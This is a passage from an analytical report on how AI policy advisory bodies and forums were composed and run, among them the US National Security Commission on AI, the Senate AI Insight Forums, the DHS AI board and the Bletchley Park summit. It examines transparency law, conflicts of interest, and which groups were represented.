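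| Andrew Moore | Google | Declined to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after staff protests, and dropped out of the JEDI competition |

In November 2020, while the commission was working on its final report, the CIA chose all four companies and IBM for a new cloud contract.

Four commissioners described their colleagues to Congress as a diverse group (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). They were diverse in profession, and included university leaders, a NASA scientist and former officials. Mignon Clyburn, a former telecoms regulator, held a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations. Jason Matheny, who had worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford and then led a Georgetown University research centre, came closest to an independent safety voice. But the commission had no trade unionist and, according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*, nobody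 from a privacy or civil rights advocacy group.

When the government announced the members, C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) predicted that the technology industry would like their conclusions. But elected politicians from both parties had chosen most of the members, and the companies had chosen none. The politicians presumably wanted advice from people who built the technology.

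### How FACA works

Congress passed FACA because advisory committees had multiplied and were not working in a consistent or open way. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 committees under the Act in the 2023 financial year. A body generally comes under FACA if it meets four conditions:

- It is a group, such as a board, panel or task force.
- A statute, the president or an agency created it, or the president or an agency "utilizes" it, which means actually managing or controlling it.
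- Its purpose is to advise the president, federal agencies or their officials.
- At least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

The Act then regulates the committee from its creation to its last meeting:

1. The committee files a charter that sets out its mission and duties.
2. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". An agency that sets up a committee by choice must submit a plan for achieving this. If Congress requires the committee, Congress is supposed to provide for balance when it writes the law.
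3. The government announces each meeting at least 15 days ahead, with a summary of the agenda.
4. The public can attend and submit written statements. A federal official approves the agenda and must be present.
5. The committee keeps minutes that list who attended and describe each matter discussed. Its papers are open to the public, subject to the same exemptions as under FOIA.

A committee can close a meeting for any of ten reasons, including to protect classified information or trade secrets. Members can also meet privately to gather information or draft papers, and under government rules a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee does not have to meet in public. Much of a committee's work can therefore happen before a public meeting begins. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some committees were not following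 the rules on minutes.

### EPIC's lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit in Washington, began asking for the commission's records and access to its meetings in February 2019. By September the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing any notices, agendas or minutes. EPIC sued that month, making three claims under FOIA, two under FACA and three under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies.

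The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so FOIA did not apply. It said that placing the commission in the executive branch would raise separation-of-powers problems because Congress had appointed most of the members. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019 because Congress had called the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", the same words FOIA uses to define an agency.

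The government then used that defeat to argue against the FACA claims, saying that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. It added that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have made the commission an all-government body. McFadden rejected both arguments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, June 2020). The members had day jobs, met as a full commission every other month and belonged to a temporary body. If private citizens in that position counted as permanent staff, he wrote, FACA "would be rather easy to avoid".

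McFadden also noted that in the same law, Congress had exempted another new body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from both FOIA and FACA, but had not exempted the AI commission from either. He dismissed the three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act but ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records.

EPIC won partly because the facts were clear. FACA does not give outsiders a right to sue, so EPIC had to ask for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling officials to do their duty. A court grants one only if the duty is plain and the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy. A plaintiff also has to know that the committee exists, which is harder when an official invites a few executives to meet regularly than when Congress creates the committee by statute.

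### What the lawsuit opened up

The commission held its first public meeting by video on 20 July 2020 and voted unanimously for a set of recommendations, as Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reports. A unanimous vote gives viewers little idea of what the members had disagreed about beforehand. The records were more informative. The court had ordered the commission to process 800 pages a month, and the documents that EPIC obtained include:

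- emails about a footnote in the commission's 2019 interim report that sharply criticised the EU's data protection law, with the names blacked out
- an unattributed report on Chinese surveillance, which called its consequences "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI
- an outside presentation that recommended AI tools for screening job applicants
- an email in which Schmidt and Work offered to help the Senate's two party leaders and told the recipient, "You are our most important customer"

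The last item, in records released by EPIC (2021), is less serious than it sounds because Congress had created the commission to advise it. The commissioners also did not necessarily agree with the presentations they received. A more useful finding is that the first working-group records EPIC obtained contained only one reference to AI's privacy risks, although the interim report had called for greater government access to data on Americans.

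The commission approved its final report in public on 1 March 2021. The report covered civil liberties more fully, and recommended risk assessments for government AI systems, an independent auditor and a stronger role for the federal privacy oversight board. EPIC welcomed these safeguards but objected that the commission had proposed no binding limits on AI and had not endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons.

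Public scrutiny may have caused some of this change. But the interim report was a progress report, and the commission had asked for public comments three days before McFadden ordered it to open its meetings. The parties settled the remaining dispute, over EPIC's legal fees, in July 2021.

### From the final report to laws and budgets

The 756-page final report called for $40 billion in federal spending on AI, which the commission described as a "modest down payment", according to Fortune (2023). Horvitz and Moore abstained from chapters 2 (the foundations of future defence) and 11 (innovation) because of perceived conflicts of interest. VentureBeat mentions no other abstentions.

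Six months later the commission announced on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". The table follows three of its recommendations.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Double non-defence spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion in 2026 | The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for 2022, when the commission's schedule implied about $2 billion |
| Give companies a 40% tax credit for building chip factories | The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 created a 25% credit and provided about $52.7 billion for the chip industry |
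| Build a national computing resource for AI researchers | A law of January 2021 set up a task force, which proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years; a pilot began in 2024 |

The first recommendation is the easiest to attribute to the commission, because a group of senators cited its $32 billion figure as their target in 2024. Budgets also matched that recommendation least, since the target required spending to double four times after 2022.

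The chip money was much larger, but the commission was not the only influence behind it. Senators had introduced a bill with a 40% credit in June 2020, and a global chip shortage later made the case for funding more urgent. Tech Transparency Project, a group that monitors technology companies, argues in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in shaping the legislation. Its evidence includes White House meeting records and lobbying disclosures, so it concerns Schmidt's wider lobbying as well as the commission's report. The largest grants went to chipmakers such as Intel and TSMC, not to the four companies whose employees sat on the commission.

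The computing resource would have been more directly useful to those companies, because researchers might rent capacity from them. However, the National AI Initiative Act, which set up the task force, took effect two months before the final report, so only the commission's earlier recommendations could have influenced the law. Universities had also been asking for the same thing.

These results are weak evidence of regulatory capture. Carpenter prefers to judge the public interest by what Congress has put into law, and Congress had asked the commission how to advance AI. Recommending more money for AI answered that question. Critics have a better argument that the commission neglected parts of its mandate. Its first report, in 2019, did not mention humanitarian law or the danger that military AI could escalate a conflict. The final report discussed both, so by then critics were objecting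 more to the commission's conclusions than to an omission.

### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt was investing in AI companies while he chaired the commission. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, EPIC, 2022) describes him as an early and substantial investor in Rebellion Defense, which builds AI for the military and has held several government contracts. The Revolving Door Project reports that Schmidt's venture capital firm and a partner put $16 million into the encryption company Duality Technologies. While he was chair, Duality won a $14.5 million contract from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. There is no evidence that Schmidt intervened in that award, and the commission had no power over contracts.

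In December 2022, after press reports about these interests, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to ask how the Pentagon had policed them (Warren, 2022). Her letter also covered the Defense Innovation Board, another Pentagon advisory body that Schmidt had chaired. In October, a spokesperson for Schmidt had told CNBC that Schmidt had complied fully with the rules.

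Schmidt had a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but the law largely allowed it, and he may well have followed the rules. Commissioners were special government employees, who work for the government for up to 130 days a year. They must disclose their finances to the government, but most of the limits on outside jobs and income do not apply to them. They are also banned from handling matters that affect their own finances, but only when the matter is a "particular matter", such as a contract with Rebellion Defense. A recommendation to spend $40 billion on AI across the whole economy probably would not count, even though it could raise the value of every AI company Schmidt had a stake in.

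The public could not judge the size of Schmidt's financial stake because the government withheld his entire disclosure form from EPIC. The form was 38 pages long, when such forms usually run to a dozen at most. That length is a sign of wealth and not evidence of misconduct. But FACA opened the commission's meetings to the public and not its members' finances, and outsiders needed to see both to tell whether a commissioner stood to profit from a position they argued for.

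A later Tech Transparency Project investigation, *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, found that Schmidt's family foundation put almost $17 million into a fund linked to the Chinese investment firm Hillhouse Capital in 2019, when he was warning Congress about Chinese AI. Hillhouse had invested in many Chinese AI companies, and the commission's own final report called it a "$60 billion behemoth". The investment seems inconsistent with Schmidt's warnings, but it does not suggest that he gave them for profit, because tougher US policy towards China would probably have hurt the fund.

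The same investigation found that in September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff to suggest AI-related meetings for a trip to China that Schmidt was making "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be happy to help. This is a clearer problem because special government employees may not ask subordinates to use official time for private purposes. However, the emails do not show what help the staff gave, and meeting Chinese AI investors could have informed the commission's work. Schmidt Futures did not respond to the Tech Transparency Project's request for comment, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, Schmidt's think tank, declined to comment.

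### Which of today's forums FACA covers

Schmidt co-founded that think tank in 2021 as a successor to the commission, and it hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including the executive director. According to Fortune (2025), he still chairs it and provides most of its money, and it hosts an annual AI Expo in Washington. Many of the same people now study the same questions there, but because the think tank is private, EPIC could not use FACA to attend its meetings.

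| Setting | Does FACA apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bilderberg and Dialog | No | Private groups run them |
| Hill and Valley Forum | No | Private organisers run it, and FACA does not cover advice given only to Congress |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | No | No agency created or controls it |
| A one-off White House lunch with executives | Usually not | Guests can give their views individually, without forming a committee |
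| An advisory board with a legal exemption | No | The exemption overrides the usual rules |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Yes | The National AI Initiative Act created it to advise the president |

Private clubs fall outside FACA mainly because of how the Supreme Court read the word "utilize" in 1989. The Justice Department regularly asked a committee of the American Bar Association to assess possible judges, and used its advice. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*, the Court held that this did not bring the committee under FACA. It said a broader reading would cover almost any group the government consulted, and could interfere with the president's power to choose judges. An official who picks up an idea at Bilderberg has a much looser relationship with the organisers than the Justice Department had with the committee.

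Lunches and task forces can also fall outside the Act if their only members are federal officials. Vice-President Dick Cheney led such a task force on energy in 2001, and environmental groups alleged that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. In 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders do not become members unless they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. Executives can therefore attend an official group's meetings repeatedly, and perhaps influence it heavily, without bringing it under the Act.

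Congress can exempt a board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in the law that creates the board, as it did for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. It has also given the homeland security secretary a standing power to exempt that department's committees. The usual reason for an exemption is that members need to discuss secrets, which FACA already allows them to do in closed meetings. A full exemption also removes the duties to announce meetings, keep minutes and balance the membership, and removing those duties is harder to justify on security grounds.

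### Proposals to close the gap

The House passed bills to strengthen FACA in 2010 and 2016, but the Senate acted on neither. The first, described in *Federal Advisory Committees* (Ginsberg 2009), would have let agency heads require committee members to disclose their conflicts of interest in full, and would have made committees publish their proceedings online. The second would have let the public recommend members and clarified members' ethics duties.

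Better balance is desirable but hard to enforce. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can apply the "fairly balanced" rule, because the Act does not say which points of view count. A commission on military AI could reasonably include a union, a privacy group, a safety researcher, an arms control expert and an ally's government, but if it included everyone with such a claim, it would soon be too large to write a report. Schmidt made a more basic objection to outside voices in 2023, when he argued that the industry should set its own guardrails because there is "no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible". His argument is a strong reason to have engineers on a commission, but a weak reason to leave out people who understand how AI affects workers or privacy, since engineers have no special expertise in those subjects.

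Neither bill would have affected a private retreat. The simplest reform to cover those is to make officials disclose which closed policy events they attend, who hosted them and who paid. European practice offers a partial model. The European Commission already required its commissioners to publish their meetings with lobbyists, and in 2025 it extended that duty to all its managers. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations.

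These registers have well-known weaknesses. An official may record an hour's conversation only as "to discuss AI", and may not record a chance meeting over dinner at all. Britain's separate register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so an AI company's own staff can lobby without joining it. Officials could also respond to stricter rules by moving conversations to phone calls and private messages. Defenders of closed forums argue that disclosure would make officials reluctant to attend, though generals and ministers still go to Bilderberg, which publishes its participant lists. Even if a register gave only names and dates, journalists could use it to work out which records to request.

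Recusal deals with conflicts of interest more directly by keeping an official out of decisions that affect a former employer or an investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published her letter asking Emil Michael, then the nominee for the Pentagon's top research job, to recuse himself from all matters involving his former clients. A published recusal would have let outsiders check whether his later dealings with AI companies complied with it.

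The objection to broad recusal is that it can leave an expert with little to do, because AI has few leading companies and someone who knows the industry well has often worked for or invested in several of them. Horvitz and Moore took a practical middle course by abstaining from two of the sixteen chapters. This would have been more convincing if the commission had also published each member's relevant interests, so readers could see who else might have been expected to abstain.

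US law already imposes cooling-off periods that bar many senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year or two after they leave, and Warren wants stricter limits. In 2025 she and the Republican senator Rick Scott questioned Austin about his decision to start a strategic advisory firm after he had promised not to become a lobbyist, according to her office's *Bipartisan Warren, Scott (Fla.) Letter Questions Biden Defense Secretary’s Decision*. Longer bans could discourage people with valuable skills from entering government. Former officials can also easily get around them by advising a company on whom to approach and what to say, without making the approach themselves. A ban on lobbying a former agency would have done little to restrict the commission's staff when they moved to Schmidt's think tank, because the commission no longer existed.

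## The US Senate's AI Insight Forums and the Homeland Security AI board

The Senate's AI Insight Forums and the Department of Homeland Security's AI board both included some of the people who are usually missing from closed forums. The Senate forums, held in late 2023, included union presidents, civil rights leaders and independent safety researchers. The board, created in 2024, included civil rights leaders but no union. Neither had to meet in public, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover Congress and the homeland security secretary exempted the board. Many speakers at the Senate forums said publicly what they wanted, so outsiders can compare their requests with the senators' later recommendations.

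### Nine private sessions

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the forums in June 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He hosted them with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Between 13 September and 6 December they held nine sessions, on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy, catastrophic risks and national security.

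The hosts moderated the discussions, invited every senator and kept reporters out. More than 60 senators attended the first of the nine forums but could not ask questions, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

Later sessions were shorter. The one on high-impact uses of AI gave sixteen speakers two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, did not get a second chance to speak about biased lending algorithms. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of time.

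Mike Capps, an AI entrepreneur who spoke at the seventh session, defended the closed format. He told Fortune (2023) that the senators who came wanted to learn, and that nobody was trying to produce a partisan moment for television. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator, said she had expected a "nothingburger" from the first session but learned a lot. The hosts did not release a transcript, but they published the participants' names and written statements, and many speakers described the discussions to reporters. Outsiders therefore know much more about these sessions than about a Bilderberg meeting.

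### Who had a seat

The official guest list for the first session, in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes people other than the powerful technology executives who, according to Fortune, were the only guests. The table gives the best-known names.

| Group | At the first session, 13 September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jack Clark (Anthropic) |
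| Other technology companies | Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (Tesla and X), Arvind Krishna (IBM) |
| Defence | Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association) |
| Unions | Elizabeth Shuler (AFL-CIO, the main US union federation), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild) |
| Civil society and research | Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights), Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) |

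The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023) counts 22 people on the panel. The official list has 31 names, probably because it includes colleagues who came with the speakers. About 60% of attendees were from large technology companies.

Later sessions were more balanced. Miller counted 108 participants in the first six sessions, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The civil society figure covers unions and think tanks as well as campaign groups. The official list for all nine sessions has 174 entries, of which 16 (about 9%) are union representatives.

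Five people appear on the list twice: Karp, Fanning, Eric Schmidt, Ylli Bajraktari (who runs Schmidt's national security think tank) and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. The first four represented defence companies or Schmidt's think tank.

The balance also depended on the subject. Five of the 15 speakers on jobs came from unions. At the national security session, one of the 21 speakers came from a union and two came from civil liberties groups.

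### The sessions on catastrophic risk and national security

The eighth session included three independent AI safety advocates: Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Schumer began by giving each of the seventeen participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", meaning how likely they thought advanced AI was to end in disaster or turn out well.

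Russell told Miller that the people who put the chance of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer. He was a little surprised that senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. This is one participant's account. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had staff in the room, also have a financial interest, but they have warned publicly about extreme risks.

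The participants also discussed whether some companies exaggerate the dangers to obtain rules that would keep competitors out. Attendees said the group quickly dismissed this theory of regulatory capture. Employees of the accused companies were present, so the dismissal is not much evidence either way.

At the ninth session, on national security, Schumer mentioned China eight times in about 450 words of opening remarks and asked Schmidt the first questions. Schmidt and most industry speakers asked for more government money. When several of them urged the government to "make big bets on AI", Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of professional and technical engineers, objected that Congress needed to strictly oversee billions of dollars in public spending. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted enforceable safeguards on security agencies, which are exempt from many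 rules that other agencies follow.

According to the senators' published summary of that session, participants agreed on the need for "robust investments" in AI. The summary records no disagreement and does not mention Biggs's objection or Toomey's request.

### What the speakers asked for and what the roadmap recommended

The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a 31-page "roadmap" for Senate committees. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that Schumer had previewed it about a week earlier at an AI conference run by Schmidt's think tank. The table compares the roadmap with requests speakers made at the sessions or in statements about them.

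| Speaker | Request | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie Castillo, National Nurses United | A legal right for nurses to bargain over AI at work; employers to prove that it is safe | Encourages efforts to consult unions and others; favours retraining |
| Claude Cummings, Communications Workers of America | A ban on abusive workplace surveillance; a right to appeal to a human | Nothing on workplace surveillance; committees should consider whether some important tasks need human involvement |
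| Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA (the actors' union) | A federal right to control one's own voice and likeness | Committees should consider whether a law is needed |
| Chris Lewis, Public Knowledge | A comprehensive national privacy law | Supports one |
| Patrick Toomey, ACLU | Enforceable safeguards for AI in national security | No such recommendation |
| Industry speakers | More federal money for AI | At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, and more for defence |

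Unions got their subjects onto the agenda but not their main demands. The roadmap says workers from "blue collar positions to C-suite executives" worry about their jobs, and it backs a bill to measure the effects of automation. But consultation is much weaker than a right to bargain, because an employer can consult a union and then ignore it.

Safety researchers did somewhat better. The roadmap asks committees to work out when the government should require AI models to be tested before release, and to assess how likely artificial general intelligence is and how dangerous it would be. This falls far short of the six-month pause in training the most powerful models that Russell and Bengio had called for in March 2023. Some frontier developers also favoured safety testing, so these passages cannot show what the independent researchers achieved by themselves.

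The firmest recommendation is the spending figure, which came from the National Security Commission on AI. The senators report that everyone at the second session, not only those from industry, supported spending at least as much as the commission had proposed. That session included Ballantyne, as well as the president of the civil rights organisation NAACP and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk. They may have agreed on the total but disagreed about how to spend it.

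Groups with stronger representation at a session tended to get more recognition in the roadmap. The section on jobs mentions unions by name, and the section on national security contains no trace of Biggs or the ACLU. But the subjects differ too much for this to be good evidence that the number of representatives affected the roadmap. Senators may associate unions with jobs and generals with defence, and may have written both the guest lists and the roadmap accordingly.

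### The shadow report and Congress

Industry groups liked the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations and said many matched the Chamber's own. Civil society reactions were "almost uniformly negative", according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*.

Some of the roadmap's harshest critics had attended the forums. Wiley called it "scant on details" in Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). The ACLU (2024) complained that senators had barely acknowledged risks to civil rights, despite "mountains of evidence" from the forums. Public Knowledge, whose president had spoken about privacy, was milder. It valued the forums for educating policymakers but thought the roadmap neglected important public interests.

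On 20 May, EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and individual advocates published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. It gathers years of research on harms from AI, along with proposals for regulation. It criticises senators for offering the $32 billion in public money for innovation without explaining how that innovation would serve the public. It also argues that any process which "begins with industry in the driver's seat" will fail the public (quoted in Axios, 2024). None of the main groups that Axios names as contributors appears on the forums' participant list.

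Schumer rejected the idea that critics had been left out, telling Michigan Public (2024) that technology companies, civil rights groups, unions and critics of AI had been "actually talking to each other". Lawfare reports that he also said the roadmap was meant to inform committees and never to produce legislation itself. But he had raised expectations in November 2023 by saying that laws on AI would take "months, not days, not years", and that elections were among his highest priorities. Neither of Senator Amy Klobuchar's two bills on AI in political advertising became law before the November 2024 election.

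By summer 2025 Congress had passed no broad AI law, and the $32 billion was still an aspiration, according to BABL AI's *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*. But the roadmap also supported action on intimate images shared without consent, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including ones made with AI. Klobuchar, who attended several of the forums, introduced the bill with Ted Cruz. The forums may have helped, but victims and their families were also campaigning for the law, and few politicians wanted to oppose it.

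### The Homeland Security board

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the creation of the AI Safety and Security Board to advise the homeland security secretary on AI in power grids, transport, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced 22 members on 26 April 2024. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists them all.

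Thirteen of the 22 members were company executives, including Altman, Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nadella, Huang and Kathy Warden, the head of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Wiley and Damon Hewitt, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, were the board's most prominent civil rights leaders. Ten members had already taken part in the Senate's forums.

The board had no union representative and no independent specialist in catastrophic risks. Of the thirteen members who gave statements for the announcement, only Delta Air Lines chief executive Ed Bastian mentioned jobs. Meta was also absent, and ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reports criticism that the board lacked developers who release their models openly. Mayorkas said it was very important to have the "key developers" because of their experience and power over the technology.

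In its official notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security cites "the sensitive nature of the subject matter" as the reason for the board's FACA exemption, but still promises a balanced membership. Members served as representatives of their organisations, not as special government employees, so the ethics rules that had applied to Schmidt on the earlier commission did not apply to them. This is normal for people whose job is to speak for an interest, but it let executives advise on safety practices for their own products without filing financial disclosures.

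The board's one major product was a voluntary framework, released in November 2024, that set out responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and bias, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The framework also recommended that public bodies not fund discriminatory technologies.

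Mayorkas said industry had been "intensely engaged" and had made the guidelines practical. He said all 23 board members at the time supported the guidelines (Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*). He also told reporters that it was "exceedingly rare" for leading developers to work directly with civil society on such questions (FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*).

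The passages on bias and discrimination may reflect Wiley and Hewitt's influence. But Biden's order had already directed agencies to protect civil rights, and the department has not published drafts that would show who added what. Hewitt had asked the Senate to require companies to test AI tools before and after deployment. The framework recommends tests, but a company could skip them without penalty.

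On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting secretary dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called this "brash and shortsighted". The department formally closed the board and seven other bodies on 7 March, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

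The dismissals removed industry executives, including Altman and Huang, as well as critics of the industry. But the executives needed the board less. On 21 January, the day after the dismissals, Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. Civil rights leaders who had worked with Biden's officials probably had fewer other ways to reach the new administration.

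### Did the seats matter?

One reading is that participants were included but had no power. Officials chose the guests, set the questions and wrote up the results. No speaker had a vote on the roadmap, and a one-page memo was enough to remove every member of the board. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that a long list of proposals was "no substitute for enforceable law" (Kak and Myers West). On this view, the presence of union and civil rights leaders mainly helped officials describe the results as balanced.

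The other reading is that the critics' presence affected the record. Senators heard a labour leader answer Ton-That's defence of facial recognition by pointing out that employers use it to watch workers, and heard Biggs challenge the companies' requests for money. Such exchanges do not happen when each side lobbies separately. The written statements are still public, so a future committee can use them.

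The shadow report complicates this second reading, because its contributors put detailed proposals on the public record without having a seat. Those with a seat could also reply to executives in front of senators, but it is unknown whether that changed any senator's mind. Drafts of the roadmap from before and after the sessions would help answer this.

The lack of legislation is a poor measure of who had power, since the companies did not get their $32 billion either. But it affected people unequally, because a developer can keep selling its models without new laws, while a nurse who wants a legal right to bargain over AI needs Congress to act.

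## From the Bletchley Park summit to the G7 lunch in Evian

Governments have also brought AI executives into international summits. Britain held the first summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 120 governments and organisations confirmed that they would attend, and universities and civil society groups outnumbered companies. In June 2026, France hosted a lunch in Evian for G7 leaders and about a dozen AI executives. Journalists who covered the lunch named no independent scientist, campaigner or union leader among the guests. Some of the difference comes from the format, since Bletchley was a two-day conference rather than a meal.

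### Who went to Bletchley Park

The official attendee list, part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, has 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and other industry entries. It names only organisations, so it does not show how many people each one sent or how senior they were.

The Bletchley list included six frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI) and two defence AI firms, Palantir and Helsing. Anthropic later partnered with Palantir, and Mistral with Helsing. These partnerships are weak evidence that the deals originated at Bletchley, because the list's 40 industry entries make 780 possible pairs, and a few later partnerships among them would be unsurprising.

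Independent safety organisations were well represented. At least seven organisations on the list specialise in the dangers of advanced AI or other extreme risks, including the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Apollo Research. Others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, study harms that AI already causes. The list includes no trade union or other workers' organisation.

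Reporters could not enter the roundtable discussions. But several chairs spoke to the press, and the British government published the chairs' summaries on the first day of the summit, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023). So outsiders learned the main points of each discussion within hours.

### The open letter and the government's answer

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of 48 British unions. The letter's date comes from Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023).

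The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International, but the unions had by far the most members. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists 12.5 million members for the AFL-CIO in the United States and 191 million for the International Trade Union Confederation.

In their letter, which the TUC published in full, the signatories complained that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most. They gave examples of present harms, such as an algorithm firing someone or a lender judging an applicant by postcode. They wanted people exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed, but did not ask for a particular law.

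They also objected that the summit focused too much on remote "existential risks" from systems built by the companies seeking to shape the rules. This put them at odds with some of the invited safety researchers. Safety researchers and unions can want quite different agendas, so inviting one group does little for the other.

The government does not appear to have answered the letter directly, but it had already explained the short guest list. In early October, Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion among about 100 people, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

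A second page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, updated the day after the letter came out, describes 24 events that ministers and officials used to gather wider views. It names six partners, none of them a union: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum and techUK, a trade association for technology companies. People at the events did raise the threat to jobs, and some warned of regulatory capture, because complicated rules could favour large companies that can afford to comply.

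Limited space explains why the government turned many groups away, but not why there were 40 industry entries and no union federation. The choice of topic is a better explanation. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) points out that work was not on the formal agenda, and a government that wants to discuss biological weapons and loss of control over AI has less reason to invite a union. The letter's signatories would reply that unions should have had a say in the agenda too.

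Some of the critics inside the summit agreed with those outside. In a statement published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, twelve civil society participants said that the organisers had invited "only a small subset" of the groups working on AI, and called for binding rules and research free of industry influence. The signatories included Deborah Raji, who had spoken at the first Senate forum seven weeks earlier, and Marietje Schaake, who had attended a Dialog retreat in 2019. Forums seem to invite the same few critics repeatedly, so the critics may be less varied than the guest lists suggest.

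### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley, the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, was among those who told Computer Weekly they wanted unions more involved in later summits (*AI Safety Summit review*). The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is best known for voluntary safety commitments that 16 AI companies signed. A week earlier, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke at an industry event with more than 50 senior business representatives, according to techUK (2024).

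The summits grew after 28 governments signed the Bletchley declaration. Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Those attending included civil society representatives and academics as well as companies. India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026.

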